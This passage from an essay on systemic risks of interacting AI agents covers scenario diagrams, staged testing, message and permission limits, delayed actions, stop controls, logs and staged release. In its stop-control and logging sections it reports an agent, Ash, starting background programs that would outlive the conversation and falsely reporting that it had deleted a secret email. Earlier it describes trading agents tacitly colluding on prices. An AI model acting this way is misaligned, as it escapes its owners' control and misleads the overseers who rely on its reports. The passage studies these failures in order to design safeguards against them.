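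Diagrams can help show how agents affect one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) develops a graphical notation for this, called Agentology, and combines it with scenarios in electricity grids and social welfare. The patterns in the grid scenario include tacit collusion over prices and herding by trading agents, which destabilises the market. The welfare scenario concerns implicit social scoring, in which interacting agents in effect end up rating people although nobody set up a rating system.

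A calendar team could draw its own diagram with an arrow from each agent's proposal to the other agent's reply. The arrows would form a loop, and the team could see that nothing breaks it. However, a scenario, like DECAI's hypotheses, is a reasoned guess, and the diagram can include only the agents and links the team thinks of.

Experiments can then show whether the guess is right. Pierucci and colleagues point out that the rules of interaction, which they vary in their experiments, are design choices. They propose five steps: choose a risk, specify the rules that might produce it, run the agents under those rules, try out changes, and compare the results with data from real use. A company that runs a marketplace can apply these steps directly because it sets the rules, but a company whose agent visits other people's marketplaces cannot. Even the marketplace company can't complete the last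 step before launch, because there are no data from real use yet.

Reid and colleagues recommend four successive stages of testing: simplified simulations, tests in a realistic but isolated environment, a small pilot with real users and extra supervision, and full release with monitoring. Each stage checks the assumptions of the one before, and the team investigates any discrepancy before continuing. The researchers warn that the pilot's extra supervision can hide problems, because supervisors may quietly correct agents that would fail without them.

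This is a good case for foreseeing kinds of failure, particularly within one organisation. The case is weaker when agents have many owners, and any list will omit failures that nobody has thought of.

### Designing for failures nobody has named

Designers can still limit the damage from an unknown failure, much as Collingridge advised. Croy's objection that this also takes foresight is weaker here, because some limits require only knowledge of normal use. If people almost never need more than six messages to arrange a meeting, the calendar software can stop after 20 and ask the user what to do. That limit would stop an endless negotiation whether the cause was incompatible timetables, a misunderstanding or something nobody had considered.

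The same reasoning applies to an agent's permissions and budget. An agent that can change only its own user's events cannot delete another user's, even if another agent tells it to. Reid and colleagues also suggest capping the number of agents that can run at once and the resources they can use. These limits make agents less useful and work best against sudden or excessive activity. An agent that slightly favours the wrong supplier every day could stay within all these limits.

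An organisation can undo an action within its own systems fairly easily by saving their state at intervals and restoring an earlier one. Once an agent has made a commitment to another company, its owner can't reverse that commitment alone and may have to negotiate or go to court. Designers can instead add a delay before an action becomes hard to reverse. For example, calendar software could hold each cancellation for ten minutes before sending it, which gives the user time to withdraw it, but this helps only if somebody can see the pending cancellations.

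A stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation. During one argument, the agent Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to block incoming messages. Another time, it answered a simple monitoring request by starting two background programs with no end point, and both would have kept running after the conversation ended. Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an agent should also stop every agent it has started, and that agents should shut down automatically after a set time in case the stop signal fails to reach them. A team should test the control while several agents are busy and count how many more actions they take after someone presses it.

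Logs help people work out what happened when they did not know in advance what to look for. Before the nine-day exchange, the owner of two agents saw what looked like an endless loop and shut one agent down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. A record of who sent each message would have shown this immediately. The record should come from the software that carries out the actions, since agents' own reports can be wrong. The agent Ash reported that it had deleted a secret email, but the message was still in the owner's online mailbox.

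Even with logs, a harm sometimes can't be traced to a single step, because it came from many reasonable actions by different agents. When different companies own the agents, each company normally sees only its own side of the exchange. Companies that expect their agents to interact regularly could agree beforehand to share the relevant records after an accident.

Releasing the product in stages limits how many people an unknown failure can reach, and gives the team evidence it cannot get from tests before launch. If a pilot has 3,000 independent sessions without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to about 0.1%. That bound applies only to conditions like those in the pilot, and a larger release changes those conditions. Going from 1,000 agents to 2,000 raises the number of possible pairs from 499,500 to 1,999,000, and may bring in new kinds of agents from outside. The team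 has to keep watching after each expansion and be able to return to the smaller release if something goes wrong.
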